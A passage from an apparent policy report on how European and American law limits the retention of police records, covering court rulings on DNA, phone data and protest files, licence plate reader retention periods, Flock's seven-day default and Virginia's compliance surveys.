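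*S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) concerned two people who were never convicted. Police arrested S. for attempted robbery when he was eleven, and a court acquitted him. They arrested Michael Marper for harassing his partner, but the couple reconciled and prosecutors dropped the case. Both asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA samples. The police refused, because English law let them keep the material indefinitely, whatever the suspect's age, the alleged offence or the verdict. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that this "blanket and indiscriminate" power violated Article 8. Parliament changed the law in 2012, and police now have to delete most unconvicted people's profiles.

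The facts of *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019) are closer to the danger of selective prosecution. John Catt, a peace campaigner from Brighton, often attended and sketched protests against a local arms factory. Some other protesters committed crimes. Police had arrested Catt twice for obstructing the highway, but no court had convicted him. In 2010 he discovered that a police database on "domestic extremism" mentioned him in 66 entries from the previous few years, some about events unrelated to the factory. Britain's Supreme Court ruled for the police in 2015, by four votes to one, reasoning that the entries were a small intrusion and that officers needed to understand how the protest group worked.

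The Strasbourg court disagreed, finding that the police had grounds to collect the information at first but not to keep it on a man in his nineties with no record of violence. Police guidance provided for a review after six years at the earliest, and the court saw no sign that anyone had carried out a meaningful one. Because no maximum retention period applied, Catt depended on officers to apply flexible guidance diligently. The government argued that removing his entries would be laborious, but the court replied that a state cannot build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty to justify refusing to delete information.

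Nobody prosecuted Catt because of his entries, but in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), officials used technology to find a protester and punish him for a minor infraction. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro in 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on social media, apparently identified him by facial recognition and traced him through the metro's cameras. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for demonstrating without notice. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression, partly because the offence was so minor and the protest harmless. The court had to infer that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The ruling had little practical benefit for Glukhin because Russia had already left the Council of Europe.

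### Does the law need a last date?

After *Catt*, it was unclear whether police files always need a maximum storage period. The Court of Justice first dealt with the most extreme case, in which Bulgarian law let the police keep a convicted person's data until death. A Bulgarian convicted of lying as a witness had completed his sentence and regained a clean legal record, but the police refused to remove his fingerprints, photograph and DNA profile. Agence Europe's *Right to erasure* reported that on 30 January 2024 the court ruled in case C-118/22 that storing such data until death for everyone convicted of an intentional offence breaches EU law. According to Digital Watch's *CJEU*, the court reasoned that not all convicted people present the same risk of future involvement in crime. The police must check periodically whether they still need the data.

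The next case involved a Czech public official known as JH. In 2016 police took his fingerprints, a DNA sample and photographs over his objections, and a court later convicted him of misconduct in office. Czech law sets no maximum period for keeping such data, but requires the police to verify at least every three years that they still need it. A Prague court ordered the police to erase JH's data, and they appealed (Court of Justice of the EU's *JH v Policejní prezidium* (2025)).

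In November 2025 the Court of Justice held in case C-57/23 that the law need not set a maximum storage period if it sets suitable dates for review and the police assess at each review whether longer storage is strictly necessary. The police may make that assessment under their own internal rules, according to the court's summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-57/23* (2025).

Allowing review in place of a deadline is sensible for fingerprints, since a burglar's may help to solve a crime twenty years later. But a review protects much less well than a deadline against officials who hold records in reserve. A deadline takes effect unless someone gets an exception, while a review lets the people who want the record decide to keep it. Swiss intelligence staff skipped required checks of their entries in more than half of cases, and the British police's reviews in *Catt* had no evident result.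 *JH* concerned identification data on people already accused of a crime, so judges could still insist on a maximum retention period for files on political activity.

### Phone and internet records

The Court of Justice has been stricter about data that covers everyone. In 2006 the EU required phone and internet companies to store traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Companies had to keep the data for between six months and two years (Agence Europe's *Most member states want new EU legislative framework*). Digital Rights Ireland, O Lachtnain's campaign group, challenged the rule, and the court struck it down in April 2014.

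The judges in *Digital Rights Ireland* objected that the directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to crime. It set no objective test for access to the data, did not require a court or independent body to approve requests, and did not vary the retention period according to how useful the data was. The judges added that such storage was likely to leave people with the "feeling that their private lives are the subject of constant surveillance", much the same harm that Schneier and Penney expect from AI.

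Several governments kept similar national laws, and the court had to decide what they could still do. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), named after a French digital rights group, ranked the purposes of storage by importance. A second ruling in a case brought by the same group, in April 2024, changed the rule on internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify a connection. Companies may now have to store the following about all their users:

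| Purpose | Data on everyone |
|---|---|
| National security, while a genuine threat exists | All traffic and location data, for a limited time |
| Serious crime | IP addresses, for a limited time |
| Any crime | Customers' identities, and IP addresses if kept strictly apart from other data |

To fight serious crime, governments can also require companies to store traffic and location data on targeted groups or places. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal's *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, France has declared a national security threat continuously since 1994. France's highest courts accept this, so general storage there has become almost permanent.

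The court treats opening stored data as a second interference with people's rights, which needs its own justification. Unlawful storage does not become lawful because police will rarely look at the data. Police may open lawfully stored data only for the purpose that justified storing it or for a more important one. They therefore cannot investigate a theft using location data that a company holds for national security.

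*H.K. v Prokuratuur* (2021) shows how this protects people from searches over petty offences. Estonian authorities had used phone records to convict a woman of several thefts, many of goods worth between 3 and 40 euros. The Court of Justice held that police may obtain records that reveal a person's private life only to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security, however short the period the records cover. It also held that whoever approves the request must be independent of the case, so a prosecutor who directs the investigation, such as the kind Jackson warned about, cannot approve it.

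The 2024 ruling concerned a French agency that sent warnings to people who illegally shared films and music. The court let the agency match IP addresses to names even for this minor offence, but required independent approval before a third match for the same person, because repeated matches could reveal what someone watches or reads. Few laws on stored records address the build-up of information about one person in this way.

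The 2020 ruling also restricted automated analysis. A government may order companies to scan everyone's traffic and location data only for national security and for a limited time. The criteria for the scan must be specific, reliable, non-discriminatory and set in advance, which excludes self-learning models. A person must check every match. These conditions would rule out using a language model to look for petty offences in the whole country's phone records, but they do not cover footage or files that an agency already holds.

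### The police argument for longer storage

The police reply that nobody knows in advance which records will matter. Elaine O'Hara disappeared in Ireland in August 2012, and her remains were found nearly thirteen months later. Investigators compared the movements of architect Graham Dwyer's work phone with those of a prepaid phone used to contact her, and a jury convicted him of her murder in 2015. Irish law at the time required companies to keep phone records for two years. Under a one-year limit, the records from the summer of 2012 would have been deleted before the police knew she had been murdered.

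Dwyer challenged the law, and in 2022 the Court of Justice in Luxembourg held that even murder does not justify storing everyone's traffic and location data, because serious crime is not a threat to national security and investigators have other means. But it left the conviction to the Irish courts, and in 2024 the Irish Supreme Court upheld it, ruling the evidence admissible.

Such cases are rare, according to the few available figures. Data gathered for the Commission's 2011 review suggested that about 90 per cent of the records police requested were no more than six months old, and about 70 per cent no more than three months. In the earlier model of an AI search, someone who commits two traceable infractions a year has an 86 per cent chance of exposure if records go back two years, and 39 per cent if they go back six months. Cutting storage from two years to six months would more than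 halve that risk and deny the police about a tenth of the records they request. Phone records alone show far fewer infractions than the model assumes, so the absolute risk would be lower for both storage periods. The lost tenth could include records from some of the most serious cases, because police forces say they often discover fraud, cybercrime and child abuse late.

There is little evidence that storing data solves crimes. Police forces questioned for a 2020 study could not say in how many cases the data had been decisive. Mildebrath and González Vidal also describe the first academic study of the effect on crime, published in 2026 and covering 11 countries from 2000 to 2019. It found that crime fell at least a year after countries introduced storage, apparently because people felt watched rather than because police made more arrests. If that is right, the fear that reduces crime may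 also keep people away from protests.

Judges have not generally required governments to prove with data that stored records help the police, but they do examine such data closely when governments offer it. In a 2024 case against Slovenia, the Strasbourg court said it had no doubt that tracing phone traffic could be valuable to the police, though nobody had proved it with data. In *S. and Marper*, Britain said that DNA profiles it would once have destroyed had linked thousands of people to crime scenes, including those of more than 100 murders. The court accepted that the database was useful, but noted that the figures did not show how many of the matches led to convictions or depended on keeping innocent people's profiles. Both courts accept usefulness as a reason to store some records, but not to store everything about everyone.

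### Plans for change in late 2026

Many governments want the EU to restore general storage. Most favour periods of about a year, and in a Council survey some called targeted storage impractical. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, suggested that it could propose new rules by the end of June 2026. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reported in July that the Commission had not published its impact assessment and that doubts in at least one influential country had made a proposal less certain. Germany is considering its own law to make internet providers store IP addresses for three months.

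A case pending at the Court of Justice could matter more than the proposal. Belgium's constitutional court has asked about a 2022 law that lets communications companies store data to combat fraud and protect their networks. In September Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, concluded that the law was incompatible with EU law, partly because it let companies choose what to keep and for how long. But he proposed that states could store everyone's traffic and location data if companies kept each type strictly separate and never combined them. The court's summary, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), notes that his opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

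Keeping different kinds of record separate would address a real danger, because a search finds more when it can combine them. But the data would still exist, and a later government could change the law and join it up again. In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026) object that the Advocate General would abandon standards the court has defended since 2014 mainly because governments refuse to follow them. Both work for digital rights groups that oppose general storage, but Belgium's history supports their claim that governments refuse to follow the standards. Courts there struck down two earlier storage laws before parliament passed this one.

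The GDPR is also under revision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have excluded some data from the definition of personal data even if someone could use it to identify a person. That might have let a contractor keep a coded index of people's conduct without any storage limit, provided another body held the names. National governments rejected the change in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They did support a broader right to use personal data for training AI, which the German news site netzpolitik.org criticised (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). According to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), they also want a new definition of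 scientific research, which could widen the research exception to storage limitation. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

EU lawmakers have already overridden one deletion order. In January 2022 the EU's data protection supervisor ordered Europol, the EU police agency, to erase data more than six months old on people with no established link to crime. That June, before Europol had finished complying, an amended regulation let it keep much of the data. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, says in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) that another proposal now under discussion would give the agency unprecedented access to personal data.

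### How well the law fits selective use

European judges ask whether storing a kind of data is necessary and proportionate, but seldom ask why an official opened a particular person's file. Suppose the driver who campaigned against the mayor lives in an EU country, and the city's cameras are there only to measure congestion. The city should have deleted her photograph within days, and an official who searched for her name would be breaking the rule against using data for other purposes. These rules protect her well if the city obeys them. They protect her much less if the police lawfully hold the photograph as evidence of speeding. An officer who opens the file to charge her can say that the search was necessary to prove a real offence, and data protection law does not require him to explain why he did not charge other drivers.

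The Court of Justice also judges how serious it is to store data by what the data reveals about private life. That test works well for phone records, but it underrates a list of someone's parking fines, unpaid fees and late tax returns. Such a list reveals little about the person's beliefs or friendships, yet it is what an official with a grudge would want. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It prohibits using only a profile of someone's personality and traits to predict that they will commit a crime, but that ban does not cover searching old records for offences that have already happened.

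A breach of the storage rules does not necessarily protect a defendant from conviction. The Court of Justice leaves the use of unlawfully stored evidence largely to national courts, as Dwyer's case showed. The driver could win damages for an unlawful search and still have to pay the fine.

A separate clause of the Convention, Article 18, forbids states to restrict people's rights for a hidden purpose. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the Strasbourg court accepted that the arrest of a former prime minister was lawful. It still found a violation of Article 18, because guards had secretly taken him from his cell at night to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about a rival's bank accounts and the earlier death of a politician. This is close to the use of offences as leverage that Darden described in Ukraine. But Vano Merabishvili was already in jail, and the judges had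 to rely on his testimony and other indirect evidence to establish that the meeting took place. Someone who gives in to a private threat before any arrest would have much less evidence to offer.

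## American retention limits and the licence plate reader experience

Americans can seldom ask a court whether the state may go on storing a police file about them, as Europeans can. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and judges have mostly applied it to the moment when officials obtain information. If an agency got a record lawfully, keeping it for another twenty years does not normally count as a search. Congress has never passed a general data protection law like the GDPR, so retention limits exist only for particular kinds of record. Licence plate readers are the best test of these limits, because American states have set limits from three minutes to five years for much the same cameras.

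### Location records and the Fourth Amendment

In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect information people give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Police investigating robberies around Detroit had obtained 127 days of location records from Timothy Carpenter's phone company without a warrant, and the records placed his phone near several of the robberies. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the police had needed a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such records let the government "travel back in time to retrace a person's whereabouts", limited only by how long the companies kept the records, which was up to five years. He added that the police need not know in advance whom they will want to follow.

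That is a fair description of a look-back search, but the Court's remedy was to require a warrant, which controls access to the records without requiring anyone to delete them. An appeals court still upheld Carpenter's conviction because it found that the investigators had relied in good faith on the law at the time.

*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose after a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The police obtained a geofence warrant requiring Google to search its users' location histories for phones that had been near the building around that time. A geofence search starts with a crime and looks for people, the reverse of a look-back search. *Carpenter* had dealt with days or months of records, and the new question was whether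 obtaining a few hours of records also counted as a search, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

On 29 June the Court held by six votes to three that they did. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the lower courts must decide whether this warrant was specific enough and had enough evidence behind it.

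An official who wants to know where a critic was last Tuesday now needs a warrant to get that information from Google. The ruling gives much less protection to records that an agency collects itself or buys. Google went further than the Court in one respect when it announced in December 2023 that it would move location histories from its servers to users' phones, leaving it with no central archive to search in response to a geofence request.

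American judges have come close to ruling on storage itself. In 2003 army investigators with a warrant to look into a client of Stavros Ganias, a Connecticut accountant, made complete copies of his hard drives. They kept the copies, including files unrelated to the client. In 2006 the government obtained a new warrant and searched the copies for evidence about Ganias's own taxes. He had altered the originals by then, so the evidence existed only because the government had kept its copies. A jury convicted him of tax evasion. An appeals panel threw out the conviction in 2014, holding that the government had no right to keep the unrelated files for so long. In 2016 the full court reinstated the conviction because the agents had acted in good faith, and declined to decide whether they should have deleted the files.

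### Files on politics and suspected crime

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after Watergate. It bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include speech, religion and protest, unless a statute authorises the record, the person consents, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and this part of it binds only federal agencies, so it does not restrict city police.

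Courts disagree about how long the law enforcement exception covers a record. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the FBI could keep a record that had been pertinent when agents made it, even if the investigation had ended. The appeals court in San Francisco took the opposite view in 2019, when it ordered the FBI to remove a 2004 memo about Antiwar.com, a news site. The FBI's local office had decided not to investigate, and the court found that the memo no longer related to any authorised law enforcement activity. The San Francisco ruling makes the Act a retention limit with no fixed deadline, while the Washington ruling lets one brief inquiry justify a permanent file even if it found nothing.

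The main federal rule that does set a number of years is 28 CFR Part 23, a regulation covering shared criminal intelligence databases funded by certain federal grants. Police may enter a person only on reasonable suspicion of involvement in crime, and may not record political or religious views unless they relate directly to that crime. They must delete the entry within five years unless they review it and find that it still meets the standard. Since they can renew an entry repeatedly, the rule is closer to the Czech review system that the EU's Court of Justice accepted than to a deadline. The regulation does not cover ordinary case files or records of passing cars.

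The federal five-year limit has worked poorly in at least one large database. In 2016, California's state auditor examined CalGang, a shared list of suspected gang members whose operators said they followed the federal rule. The auditor found more than 600 people whose deletion dates were beyond the five-year limit, many of them more than a century away. The database also listed 42 people who were supposedly under a year old when police entered them, 28 of them for admitting to gang membership. These errors were careless rather than malicious, and nobody outside the police had noticed them because most of the people listed did not know they were in the database.

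### Foreign intelligence under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual court order for each. The agencies also collect what Americans write to those foreigners. The rules that the surveillance court approved generally allow the National Security Agency to keep unreviewed messages until five years after the yearly certification that authorized their collection expires. The agency can keep material longer if analysts identify it as foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Congress wrote a similar five-year limit into a 2014 law on communications that agencies intercept without any court order, and again made an exception for evidence of a crime, which is the material that matters most to someone who fears selective prosecution.

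The five-year limit did little to stop the FBI from running look-back searches on Americans. Court opinions released in 2023 describe FBI searches of the Section 702 archive for 133 people arrested around the protests of 2020 and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department concluded that only eight of the terms in the donor search had sufficient ties to foreign influence. The FBI was looking for recent messages, which any plausible retention limit would have left in place. Congress responded in 2024 by restricting access, forbidding most FBI searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

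The programme's legal basis, Section 702 of FISA, was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force continue until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*. The privacy group EPIC (2026) noted that the surveillance court had recertified the programme until March 2027, so the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called warnings that surveillance would "go dark" a myth. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme (Michigan Public, 2026). Congress had still not renewed the law on 18 July, according to ModernAction's *Congress has not renewed a major surveillance law after Section 702 lapsed* (2026).

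Much of the debate in Congress was about whether agents should need a warrant to read Americans' messages, which is again a question of access. Without renewal, new collection should stop when the certification expires, but under the five-year rule messages from the programme's last year could remain in storage until 2032.

### What a plate reader stores

A licence plate reader is a camera on a pole or police car, with software that reads the plate of each passing vehicle. It stores a picture, the plate number, the time and the place. Systems from Flock Safety, a leading supplier, also record features such as make, colour or a roof rack. The Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over 'surveillance' network* calls this a digital fingerprint and reports that the company has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states.

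Police use the cameras in two ways. The software can compare each plate with a list of stolen cars or wanted people, alert an officer at once to a match, and discard the picture if there is none. An officer can also search past sightings by typing a plate or describing a car. Only this second use needs an archive and allows a look-back search, so it is the use that a retention limit restricts.

Agencies can share access to their cameras, so a single search can cover hundreds of towns. The public radio station WMRA (2025) reported that police searched the images from Bridgewater, a small town in Virginia, nearly 7 million times in twelve months. Few of those officers were likely interested in Bridgewater, but every search of the networks it had joined included its images.

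Plate readers seldom film an offence, but a sighting might show that someone broke a court order to stay away from a house, or that a car is kept at an address other than the one on its registration. It might also contradict what someone told a federal investigator. An official who wanted only to embarrass a critic could search the archive for the critic's car parked outside a clinic or a lover's flat.

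Courts have generally allowed police to run these cameras without a warrant because drivers are on public roads. Massachusetts's highest court accepted the use of four cameras on two bridges in 2020 but warned that enough cameras in enough places would amount to a search. After *Chatrie*, defendants have a stronger argument that many sightings of one car need a warrant, though that case concerned phones.

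### Three minutes to five years

Route Fifty's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) reports that more than a dozen states regulate plate readers, but there is no consistent national framework. Retention limits range from three minutes in New Hampshire to five years in Alabama, according to the Royal Examiner, a Virginia newspaper.

To see what the difference means for a driver, suppose the cameras record her car four times a day, a realistic rate for a city with many readers. A lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, alleged that the city's cameras had recorded one resident 526 times in about four and a half months.

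| State | Usual maximum | Sightings on file at four a day |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | almost always none |
| Maine, Virginia, Washington, Connecticut | 21 days | 84 |
| Minnesota | 60 days | 240 |
| Montana, North Carolina | 90 days | 360 |
| Georgia | 30 months | about 3,650 |
| Alabama | 5 years | about 7,300 |

Most of these states let police keep images longer when they are evidence in an investigation. New Hampshire has the narrowest exceptions, such as when an alert has led to an arrest or found a car that police were looking for. Its rule still allows stolen-car alerts but makes it practically impossible to search past movements. With 84 sightings, an officer could still work out where a driver sleeps, works and worships, but not which meeting she attended last spring. Under the Georgia or Alabama limit, the officer could probably identify the meeting too, if there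 was a camera nearby.

In California, the Highway Patrol may keep data for up to 60 days, while other agencies must publish a policy but can choose their own limit. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have applied the 60-day limit more widely. Police argue against short limits by citing cases they solved using older sightings.

### Flock's seven-day default

A supplier's software settings can influence more agencies than one state's law. On 13 August 2026 Flock's chief executive announced that the company would cut its recommended and default retention period from 30 days to seven. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) also introduced an "Evidence Mode", which lets detectives set aside particular sightings for an active case and is free to police forces that adopt the seven-day period.

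No customer has to adopt the default. Existing customers keep the period they already had, new ones can choose a longer one where state law permits, and Flock Safety says that private customers, such as shops, keep their own terms. Williamsburg Independent's *James City cuts Flock data retention period* (2026) reports that one Virginia county cut its period from 21 days to 14 after the announcement, and that nearby jurisdictions also stayed above seven days. WTVR's *Richmond Police will cut Flock camera data retention* (2026) reports that Richmond's mayor promised to cut the city's period from 21 days to seven, but that a state delegate wanted the city to cancel the contract.

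Langley justified seven days with the company's own figures, in which over 90 per cent of searches without a full plate went back no more than a week. That supports a short limit for detectives who have a crime and a vague description of a car. But the figures leave out searches with a full plate, which an official who has already chosen a person will normally have. Flock published no comparable figure for how far back full-plate searches go.

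The company was responding to scandal as well as to its data. The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days* reports nearly 50 documented cases in which police officers misused the network. Langley also promised that every police search will need a case code, that software will look for unusual activity, and that an account that behaves abnormally will lock until an administrator reviews it. A case code is a stronger check than a free-text reason because an auditor can look the case up. However, an officer could still use the code of an unrelated case, and the administrator who reviews the alert works for the same force. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, replied that many of the changes fell short and attributed the threat to the network's size and the sharing of location data across it.

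A short retention limit would not have prevented some of the known misuse. The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock's cameras 228 times over four months to follow his former girlfriend and her new partner, and someone who checks that often needs only a few days of stored records.

### Virginia's two surveys

Virginia gives the clearest evidence on whether agencies obey a limit. Its law, in effect since 1 July 2025, requires police to delete plate sightings after 21 days unless they are part of an investigation or prosecution. It allows searches only for listed purposes, chiefly criminal investigations with reasonable suspicion that someone committed a crime. An officer who starts from a name and hopes to find a crime lacks that suspicion.

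The Virginia State Crime Commission, a body of legislators and officials that advises the state's General Assembly, surveyed all 361 of the state's law enforcement agencies and published the results in January 2026. The survey was mandatory, but only 251 agencies replied. Of these, 159 used plate readers, and 33 of those, about one in five, reported keeping data longer than the 21-day limit that had been in force for a few months. Some may have been ignoring the limit, while others may not yet have changed an old 30-day setting. The car news site Carscoops did not allow for the second possibility when it concluded that police were widely ignoring the rules. The 110 agencies that did not reply are a bigger uncertainty, since agencies that skip a compulsory survey may also be careless about deletion.

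The second survey appeared in November. Nearly every agency with readers replied this time, and the number that reported keeping data for more than 21 days had fallen to seven, according to Cline (2026), in *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns*. That is just under 4 per cent of the 191 agencies now using readers. Agencies with no policy on the cameras fell from 26 to six, and those continuously sharing data with police in other states fell from 20 to four. Since more agencies replied than before, the improvement is not a result of non-compliant agencies dropping out of the survey.

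Deletion is probably one of the easier privacy rules to obey, because an administrator sets the retention period once in the supplier's software and the system then removes old images automatically. But both surveys rely on what agencies report about themselves, and by November police chiefs knew which answer was expected and legislators were discussing penalties. The commission's staff could not determine whether agencies fully complied with the law. A correct setting also does not show what happened to images that an officer had already exported or copied into a case file.

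Outsiders have trouble checking how police use plate data. WHRO's *Some Virginia lawmakers want more transparency for data* (2026) reports that the law lets agencies keep their plate data and search logs secret, even from public records requests. An agency can therefore refuse to show the log to a driver who suspects that an officer looked her up. Journalists were still able to analyse about 200,000 logged searches for WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. 'Why?' isn't always clear* (2026). The law requires officers to give a reason for each search, but many of the reasons were vague.

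### Sharing and who enforces the rules

Once another agency has run a search, the original owner's retention limit no longer applies to the results. Virginia's law is meant to prevent this by requiring a court order, warrant or subpoena before federal or out-of-state police get the data. Yet 20 agencies acknowledged that they had shared data unlawfully since January, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia Crime Commission backs letting police share license plate reader data* (2026). Prosecutors had charged only two officers.

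Other states have had the same problem. An audit by Berkeley's police in July 2025 found that outside agencies had searched the city's plate data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies. The next month, Illinois officials found that Flock had broken state law by giving Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data through its national search, according to the City of Berkeley (2026).

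Anton Bell, the chief prosecutor in Hampton, Virginia, and a member of the commission, gave the best defence of the officers. He argued that legislators had wanted to stop abuses such as stalking a former partner, while most violations involved helping agencies like the FBI with a crime in progress. After a shooting at Old Dominion University, for example, a Smithfield officer gave the FBI plate data without a court order, and the local prosecutor declined to charge him. It is hard to see what good a prosecution would have done. The statute's drafting may be part of the problem. Cline notes that it bars sharing with outside databases but does not expressly bar giving data directly to an outside officer.

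The small number of charges still shows a weakness in using criminal law to protect stored records. Prosecutors decide whether to charge the police they work with, and understandably they usually don't. If a record helped them charge a mayor's critic, they would have even less reason to prosecute the officer who found it.

In November the commission voted unanimously to recommend allowing an exception for emergencies that threaten bodily harm and decertifying officers who break the sharing rules, which would end their police careers in the state. It also backed a fine of $5,000 for each record an agency shares improperly. If each sighting counted as one record, handing over 21 days of the driver who passes four cameras a day would cost a force $420,000. A fine of that size might deter a police chief, but only if someone outside the force could discover the breach. The General Assembly will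 consider the recommendations from January 2027. Several legislators would prefer to ban the cameras, and more than 40 of the 191 agencies are ending or reviewing their programmes.

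## Reasons to keep records

Before Virginia set a 21-day limit on keeping license plate sightings, police chiefs there argued against limits of eight hours and eight days. The Virginia Association of Chiefs of Police's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Success Stories from Virginia* illustrates how a short limit can hinder detectives. In one county, leads in a hit-and-run that nearly killed a four-year-old took weeks to develop, and the police say they would never have found the driver without thirty days of data. In Pulaski, someone fired eight shots into a trailer with four children inside. The town's police got access to the cameras 20 days later and found that the suspect's car had entered town within an hour of the shooting, although he had told them it was not there that day.

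Some crimes are discovered even later. In five meetings, an elderly man with memory problems handed about $160,000 to fraudsters posing as bank couriers. A detective in Franklin linked a car to at least two of the meetings, but the other three had taken place more than thirty days before the victim reported them, and the records of sightings from those days were gone.

The chiefs chose these cases to make a point, and their list leaves out searches that found nothing. Some successes needed no archive. In one, a man shot his partner and officers located his car within minutes. One chief who wants thirty days of storage conceded that in a murder inquiry the useful video came from a shop's cameras.

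Some searches of a person's past records are legitimate. Fairfax County detectives caught a group defrauding a shop, then searched their car's movements over the previous thirty days and linked them to cases in several other states. The detectives chose the people before looking for other offences, but the fraud had already given them grounds for suspicion. A retention limit blocks a search like this along with spiteful ones, while an access rule could allow it.

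### How quickly the value falls

Case statistics are better evidence than anecdotes of how long records need to be kept. In *Bedeutung der IP-Adresse in der Bekämpfung des sexuellen Missbrauchs von Kindern* (2023), Martina Link, vice-president of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, gave a committee of the German parliament figures on 66,074 cases from 2022 that began with an American clearing house for reports of child abuse images. Each included an internet address, which police can trace to a customer only while the internet provider still has the record. Her office calculated how many addresses would have been traceable under different storage periods.

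| Storage period | Share of cases traceable | Cases gained over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 76.3% | 50,425 |
| 14 days | 84.5% | 5,399 |
| 21 days | 88.4% | 2,613 |
| 26 days | 90.2% | 1,188 |

The second week of records adds about a tenth as much benefit as the first. Over such short periods, the chance that an archive holds something against a given person rises almost in proportion to the time it covers, so each extra week adds about as much risk as the last but less benefit. However, the 6,449 cases still out of reach after 26 days all involve suspected child abuse material, and a legislator who picks a short limit has to accept losing some of them.

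The calculation is hypothetical. In a sample of 1,000 real cases, when the largest providers kept IP addresses for a week at most, police succeeded through the IP address in 41 per cent and through a phone number or email address in another 34 per cent. Losing one kind of record therefore did not always end an inquiry.

The German government relied on this research in its bill to make providers store IP addresses for three months, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The government points out that abuse reports are not typical and that addresses in other investigations can be much older. That is a fair reason not to read too much into the table, but the government had little other evidence. The federal states could not say how many more inquiries a three-month period would have allowed. The BDK, a detectives' union, supports the bill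 and warns that data protection must not become structural protection for offenders.

The same bill contains the best reply to the argument about late discovery. Under it, prosecutors could order a company to preserve the traffic data of people connected with a crime for up to three months, before they have grounds to read it, and a court could extend the order. North Carolina General Assembly's *Preservation and disclosure of records* works similarly for license plate sightings, which police must delete after 90 days unless they make a preservation request or obtain a search warrant. Preservation helps when someone reports a crime promptly but detectives work slowly. It does not help the man in Franklin, because nobody can preserve data that a computer has already erased.

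American evidence on older records is mixed. The California State Auditor (2020) examined six months of licence plate searches by four police agencies. Where investigators gave a date range, at least 84 per cent of searches in Fresno, Marin and Sacramento were for images no more than six months old. In Los Angeles, which kept images for five years, the figure was 42 per cent, and half of its 28,874 searches went back more than a year. These figures are counts of searches, not solved crimes, so they don't show whether Los Angeles detectives had more use for old images or searched them because they were there. None of the four agencies had considered how useful older images were when setting its retention period.

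### Evidence that clears people

Old records can also clear innocent people. After a drive-by shooting in Henrico County, Virginia, police found a car in the plate reader system that roughly matched the suspect's. Its thirty-day history showed it taking the same route at the same times, probably a commute, so they ruled out the driver without making contact. The police said that otherwise several patrol cars would very likely have stopped the driver at gunpoint. However, the driver came under suspicion only because of the same plate readers.

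A defendant has little legal claim on records that the state has deleted. The U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Trombetta* (1984) concerned drivers who had failed an alcohol breath test. The machine measured each breath and then flushed it out with clean air. The drivers said that police could have saved a sample, which might have shown that the machine was wrong. The justices unanimously ruled against them, holding that the state has to preserve evidence only if its value to the defence was apparent before it was destroyed and the defendant could not reasonably get anything comparable elsewhere. They also noted that the officers had acted in good faith and followed their normal practice.

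Four years later, in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court made the rule stricter for defendants. In 1983 a man had abducted and assaulted a ten-year-old boy in Tucson, Arizona. The boy identified Larry Youngblood, who said he was the wrong man. Police had failed to refrigerate the boy's clothing, so the laboratory could not get useful results from the semen on it. The Court held that losing evidence that might have helped a defendant violates the Constitution only if the police acted in bad faith, and that these officers had been negligent at worst. Bernstein (1990) argued in *Fourteenth Amendment* that earlier cases did not support this narrowing of defendants' rights.

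Youngblood was innocent. In 2000, a laboratory used better methods to get a DNA profile from the remaining evidence, and it did not match his. The profile later matched another man, who was convicted in 2002. If the police had thrown the material away after Youngblood's trial, he would probably still have a conviction for assaulting a child.

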